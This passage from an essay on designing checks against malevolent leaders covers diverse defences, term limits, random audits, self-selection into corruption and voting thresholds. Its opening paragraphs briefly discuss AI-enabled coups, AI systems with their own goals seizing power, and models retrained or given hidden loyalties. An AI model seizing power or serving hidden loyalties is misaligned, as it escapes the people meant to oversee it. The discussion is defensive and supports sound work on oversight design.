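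A leader may hesitate to replace people with AI because doing so requires trusting the AI. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argues that anyone attempting such a takeover would make it very easy for AI systems with their own goals to seize power instead, because few humans would be left to check them. This risk might deter a careful leader, but it offers little reassurance to everyone else.

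AI systems can also be trained to refuse. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models tells them not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. A system that reliably followed such a rule could be a better check than 20 frightened employees, since it has no career to protect. But the company that trains the system can retrain it, so the rule's protection depends on the controls on who can change it. Davidson and colleagues recommend outside audits for hidden loyalties and giving more than one group access to the most capable systems.

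Brundage and colleagues propose using AI to help auditors, for example by summarizing material too sensitive to hand over and by monitoring systems continuously. That might replace some of the lost witnesses, provided the company's leader doesn't control the monitoring system.

Employees have not always sided with the overseers. At OpenAI in 2023, the directors' decision to dismiss the chief executive failed mainly because employees opposed it. If AI did most of a company's work, a mass resignation would be less of a threat, and a board could dismiss a chief executive without the company collapsing. That would help only if the board, not the chief executive, controlled access to the AI systems. By Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, so boards may have to decide fairly soon who controls that access.

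## Designing checks to catch the people a screen misses

Most structural checks, including the boards, trusts and auditors around AI companies, have to restrain whoever ends up in charge. But the malevolent people who get past a decent screen tend to be more patient and charming than those it catches, and an organization that knows this can design its checks with such people in mind.

### Three ways to make failures less alike

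Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways engineers try to stop two defences from failing together. The simplest is separation, which means removing as many shared causes of failure as possible. For example, engineers give two computers separate power supplies. A police force does something similar if it stops the department that investigates misconduct from also hearing vetting appeals. Separation can at best make the failures independent, and it will usually fall short of that because both defences still face the same person.

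Forced diversity means making the two defences work differently, so that the influences they still share affect them in different ways. In software, for example, a project manager might require two teams of programmers to use different algorithms. If an organization's recruiters rely on interviews and references, its overseers could work mainly from bank records, contracts and what suppliers tell them. A charming candidate would then need some other skill, such as forging documents, to get past both. Nobody can say in advance how much this will help.

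Tailored diversity requires knowing where each defence is weak, so that the next one can be strongest there. For example, engineers might pair two pieces of hardware that are most reliable at different temperatures. If interviews mostly miss people who are patient and good company, the checks should be hardest for those people to beat, even if that makes the checks easier for others. In principle, this could reduce joint failure to zero, though every real defence lets some people through.

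Keeping the two defences strictly apart can also do harm. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, report that the argument against using separately written application software on the Boeing 777 was that isolating the teams would hinder communication. They reply that isolation is a matter of degree. Correcting a specification mistake for every team removes a likely cause of faults in all the programs, but may also spread one mistaken view of the problem.

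Recruiters and directors face the same tradeoff. If three former subordinates refused to give a reference, the board should hear about it so it can watch for the same trouble. If the recruiters say only that they cleared the candidate, the directors will probably trust the clearance too much, as Madoff's investors trusted the SEC.

### Worse on average, better in combination

In the invented example, the screen misses 10% of clumsy candidates and 70% of skilled ones. Suppose the organization now rebuilds its checks, spending less on catching open rule-breaking and more on comparing documents with outside records. Clumsy officeholders would then capture the checks more often than before, and skilled ones much less often.

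| | Original checks | Tailored checks |
|---|---|---|
| Capture rate, clumsy | 10% | 20% |
| Capture rate, skilled | 60% | 10% |
| Average capture rate | 15% | 19% |
| Clumsy people who defeat both defences | 9 | 18 |
| Skilled people who defeat both defences | 42 | 7 |
| Joint failure | 5.1% | 2.5% |

The new checks prevent 35 captures by skilled candidates and allow only nine more by clumsy ones, because the screen has already turned away 810 of the 900 clumsy candidates. The original checks would still do better if tested without the screen. Multiplying the average failure rates would now give 3.0%, which is more than the true figure, because the two failures have become negatively correlated. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about intrusion detectors, where the best pair to buy may not be the two that rank highest individually.

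For each type of attacker, the screen and the checks together can't fail more often than whichever is better against that type, whether or not their failures are independent. With the tailored checks, the better defence fails 10% of the time against each type, so joint failure can't exceed 10%. This holds even if luck at the interview carries over completely into office, perhaps because the same friend on the board helped both times. With the original checks the limit is 15%, which is no better than the checks alone.

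The tailored checks depend on a good screen. Without a screen, they fail against 19% of malevolent people, compared with 15% for the original checks. With the weaker screen used earlier, which misses 40% of clumsy malevolent people and 90% of skilled ones, they reduce joint failure only from 9.0% to 8.1%. An organization that tailors its checks therefore has to maintain the quality of its screening.

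Nobody knows whether a real board could cut the capture rate for skilled people from 60% to 10%, but a smaller drop would be enough. If the rate for clumsy people doubles to 20%, the change reduces captures overall as long as the rate for skilled people falls below about 47%.

### Measures that don't depend on trusting the leader

The most promising measures work the same way whether or not the overseers like the leader, since directors can't simply decide to be harder to charm. A patient leader may still find a way around each of them.

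Outsiders can appoint the overseers, which stops a leader from directly filling the board with people like themselves. But a charming leader could befriend the outsiders, or offer to draw up the shortlist, since the outsiders may not know many suitable people. Even then, an appointing body slows the leader down. Suppose it has five members and replaces one a year, and the leader influences every replacement. The leader needs three years to control the appointing body, then two more to gain a majority on a nine-seat board with three vacancies a year. That takes five years in total, compared with two if the leader filled the board directly.

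Fixed terms limit the time a leader has to weaken the checks. But *Selection Effects in Constitutional Law* (Vermeule, 2004) points out that a term limit threatens the most senior people in an institution, who are well placed to change the limit. Officeholders don't have this reason to oppose a minimum age for office, because they have all already reached it. Republicans in the US Senate adopted term limits for their committee chairs in 1996, and seven years later senior senators interpreted the rule narrowly, just before it would have kept them from the chairs they wanted.

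A leader can also govern through someone else. In the 1960s Alabama barred its governors from serving two terms in a row, and in 1965 the state senate blocked George Wallace's attempt to change the rule. His wife Lurleen ran in 1966 and won, and voters understood that he would keep making the decisions. The state relaxed the rule in 1968, and Wallace was governor again by 1971.

Term limits have another drawback, because each election is also a screen and term limits reduce the number of elections a legislator faces. If each election removed a fifth of the bad legislators, 64% of them would remain after two elections and 33% after five. Vermeule cites work by the political scientist Jeffrey Mondak suggesting that term limits would lower the quality of legislators for this reason. The argument is much weaker for skilled malevolent people, who would keep winning elections while they gathered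 power.

Overseers also need fixed terms and pay that the leader can't cut. The United States Constitution forbids Congress to reduce a federal judge's salary. As Vermeule describes it, legislators were reluctant to raise judges' salaries because they knew they could never reverse the increase, so they let inflation erode them instead. At 3% inflation, a frozen salary loses about a quarter of its value in ten years. If salaries were linked to prices, a hostile government would have to repeal the link openly to reduce their value this way.

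Two-person authority means that a leader can't move large sums or dismiss an auditor without a second signature. A patient leader can make many harmless requests until signing becomes a habit. Drawing the second person at random from a pool makes this harder. If the leader has won over four of twenty possible signatories, a random draw picks one of them 20% of the time. But a leader who can resubmit a refused request has a 49% chance of drawing an ally at least once in three attempts, so every refusal has to go on record and stay in force.

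Automatic triggers start a review without anyone having to accuse the leader. An auditor's resignation might be one trigger, or the departure of several senior managers within a year. Similarly, American bank regulators encourage banks to make staff in sensitive jobs take two weeks off in a row, because many frauds can't continue when someone else does the work.

A leader who knows what triggers a review can stay just short of it. Madoff's client statements usually showed that he had sold their shares by the end of each quarter, the date for which large investment managers must report their holdings. Random reviews are harder to dodge. If auditors examine a random 5% of a leader's decisions, and 40 of those decisions are improper, they have a 13% chance of missing them all. A leader who makes only ten improper decisions has a 60% chance of escaping, but will presumably have done less damage.

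Protected reporting channels let subordinates reach the board without going through the leader. They could be especially useful against charm, since the managers in Babiak's study who impressed people with their presentations got poor ratings as colleagues. The leader's best defense is probably to tell the directors, months before any complaint, that a certain person has become difficult. Treating most subordinates well also helps the leader, because the few victims then look like exceptions. To counter this, the board could have someone outside the organization keep every report for years and ask people who have left what they saw, since a charming leader can explain away a single complaint more easily than several from people who never met one another.

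### How checks change who applies

Economists and lawyers who study constitutions often follow David Hume's advice that "every man ought to be supposed a knave", and ask how the rules will make knaves behave. Vermeule argues that they should also ask what sort of people the rules bring into office over time.

One of Vermeule's examples is the protection of officials from lawsuits. American judges, legislators and prosecutors are immune from claims for damages over their official acts, and most other officials have partial immunity. The Supreme Court has argued that able people would otherwise avoid public office. Vermeule suggests that removing immunity might instead improve the pool of candidates. Those who respect citizens' rights expect few lawsuits, so the change would matter little to them, while those who intend to violate those rights would expect many and be more likely to stay away.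 He doesn't claim that this would happen, only that the usual analysis leaves it out.

The argument depends on what candidates expect. A skilled manipulator who expects to keep victims quiet won't worry much about lawsuits, so ordinary checks may mostly deter the clumsy. Suppose that malevolent people know how often the checks stop people of their type, but not how they themselves would fare, and that the share of each type who never apply is half the share the checks would stop. With the original checks, 45% of the clumsy and 20% of the skilled stay away, which raises the skilled share of malevolent applicants from 10% to 14%. Joint failures fall from 51 to 39. With the tailored checks, 40% of the clumsy and 45% of the skilled stay away, and joint failures fall from 25 to 15. The tailored checks deter more of the skilled, whom the screen is worst at catching. Real candidates can't judge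 their chances this accurately, and narcissists probably overrate theirs, so the true effect would be smaller.

Lower pay is unlikely to deter people who want power. Vermeule thinks halving the American president's salary would hardly change who runs, because the power and prestige are worth so much more than the salary. A legislature that wants to discourage such people has to reduce what they could do in the job, for example by removing their control over appointments.

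In *Self-Selection into Corruption*, Brassiolo, Estrada and colleagues (2020) tested whether a chance to steal changes who wants a job. They recruited 398 students at a private university in Bogotá and first measured their honesty by having each roll a die 40 times in private and paying more for higher reported totals. About 30% reported totals that an honest person would reach only 1% of the time.

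The students then chose between two jobs. One was adding up numbers, with pay depending partly on results. The other was dividing a fund, worth about $4.50, among five charities for a fixed payment. Some groups knew the fund would be real banknotes, and others knew it would be toy money. Nobody would watch them put the notes into the envelopes.

Real money reduced the share of students who chose the charity job by 10 percentage points, or about a third. The share fell by 17 points among students who had not reported suspiciously high dice totals, but rose by 6 points among those who had. Seven in ten of the students who chose the job with real money kept some of it, and together they took 45% of the funds.

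A third set of sessions tested whether the temptation itself had made people steal. Students chose the job expecting toy money and were then switched to real banknotes. Fewer than one in ten kept any, about the same as when the notes were worthless. Nearly all the theft came from people who had known about the cash when they chose the job.

This is good evidence that loose controls can attract the wrong people, but the sums were small and the subjects were students. Only about a fifth of the students offered the real-money job chose it, so the theft figures depend on roughly 30 people. The dice task measures petty cheating, and nobody knows whether it predicts malevolence. Brassiolo and colleagues also describe earlier studies in which public sector jobs appealed more to dishonest students in India and to honest students in Denmark. Corruption might explain that contrast, but the two countries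 differ in many other ways.

### Do rules written for knaves create them?

Strict checks could also make honest people behave worse. In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, Frey (1997) accepts that a constitution has to deter people who would exploit it, but argues that laws expressing distrust may destroy everyone else's goodwill.

Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001), in *Trusting Constitutions*, take the mechanism from psychology. When an outsider starts controlling something people do for its own sake, they may leave the responsibility to the outsider. For example, asylum patients who were paid to make their beds became less willing to do it unpaid. The effect reverses if people feel the outsider is supporting them.

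Their main evidence on citizens comes from tax evasion in the 26 Swiss cantons in 1965, 1970 and 1978. In the cantons with the most direct democracy, the share of income that taxpayers concealed was 7.7 percentage points below the average, after adjusting for factors such as tax rates, incomes and audit frequency. More audits and bigger fines made no statistically clear difference. The result fits Frey's view, but a long habit of cooperation might explain why a canton has both more referendums and more honest taxpayers.

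Evidence about taxpayers may also not apply to leaders. Referendums, which Frey recommends, constrain politicians rather than show trust in them, as when a prime minister has to win one before changing the constitution. The experiment in Bogotá also casts doubt on the idea that honest people mainly resent controls. If they did, the unguarded cash should have attracted them, but they avoided it. Brassiolo and colleagues suggest that honest students cared about their reputation or disliked being part of something corrupt. Some checks may therefore make a job more attractive to honest people, because nobody will suspect them of stealing.

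Even a small loss of goodwill could outweigh the benefit of better checks, because most leaders are harmless. Suppose again that 10 of every 1,000 candidates are malevolent. The tailored checks reduce the expected number who get past both defences from 0.51 to 0.25. If the new rules also turned one in a thousand of the other 990 into bad leaders, they would add about one bad leader. The rules would then be worth having only if a malevolent leader who has captured the checks does at least about four times as much damage as an ordinary leader gone bad. A malevolent president who had captured the checks would easily do that much.

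According to Frey and colleagues, control does less harm when the people subject to it helped to decide on it, and more when the controller and the controlled deal with each other closely. The second point favours automatic checks on everyone over close monitoring of one leader by a suspicious director. The first is harder to apply, because a malevolent leader who helps write the rules can weaken them. An organization could let its leaders write rules that apply only to their successors, although a leader who plans never to leave might have little interest in writing them.

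### Deadlock, false accusations and captured overseers

A check that can stop a bad decision can also stop a good one. Littlewood and Strigini note that the designer of a voting system can require a larger majority to reduce the risk that bad actors get their way, but this raises the risk of reaching no decision. Suppose a panel of five has to approve a leader's major decisions. Each member independently has a 30% chance of being talked into a harmful decision and a 90% chance of supporting a good one.

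| Votes needed | Harmful decisions that pass | Good decisions that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 1% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 41% |

Requiring unanimity would make the organization nearly ungovernable, and its members would soon look for ways around the panel. It seems sensible to require four votes for the few decisions that would weaken the checks themselves, such as dismissing an auditor, and three for the rest.

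False accusations will far outnumber true ones if the trigger for a review is at all sensitive. Suppose a trigger flags every malevolent leader and, each year, 2% of the harmless ones. If 10 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent and the screen misses 16% of those 10, more than nine in ten flags would concern harmless people. A harmless leader would have an 18% chance of being flagged at least once in ten years. Littlewood and Strigini count false alarms among the drawbacks of adding another intrusion detector, and here a false alarm can also damage someone's reputation.

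The best way to protect innocent leaders is to make the first stage of a review routine and private. If a flag leads to two days of comparing invoices with bank statements, an innocent leader loses little. Suspending people as soon as they are flagged would punish many harmless leaders, and a skilled manipulator could remove an honest rival by arranging the right complaint.

Powerful overseers are also attractive targets for people who want to misuse their power. Littlewood and Strigini describe an attacker who breaks into one of several computers and uses it to corrupt the rest, so that the extra computers add ways in instead of protection. An auditor whose report every other overseer relies on would be an obvious target, as would a director who could suspend the leader without anyone else's agreement. If five directors each had that power, and each had an independent 5% chance of being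 malevolent or under someone else's control, there would be a 23% chance that at least one of them was.

By Vermeule's reasoning, giving overseers power over leaders would also attract malevolent people to the overseer's job. An organization should therefore screen its overseers as carefully as its leaders, and let a single overseer delay a decision or start a review but not remove anybody. A ten-day delay ordered in bad faith is a nuisance, but an overseer who can dismiss the leader might use that power to get an ally into the top job.
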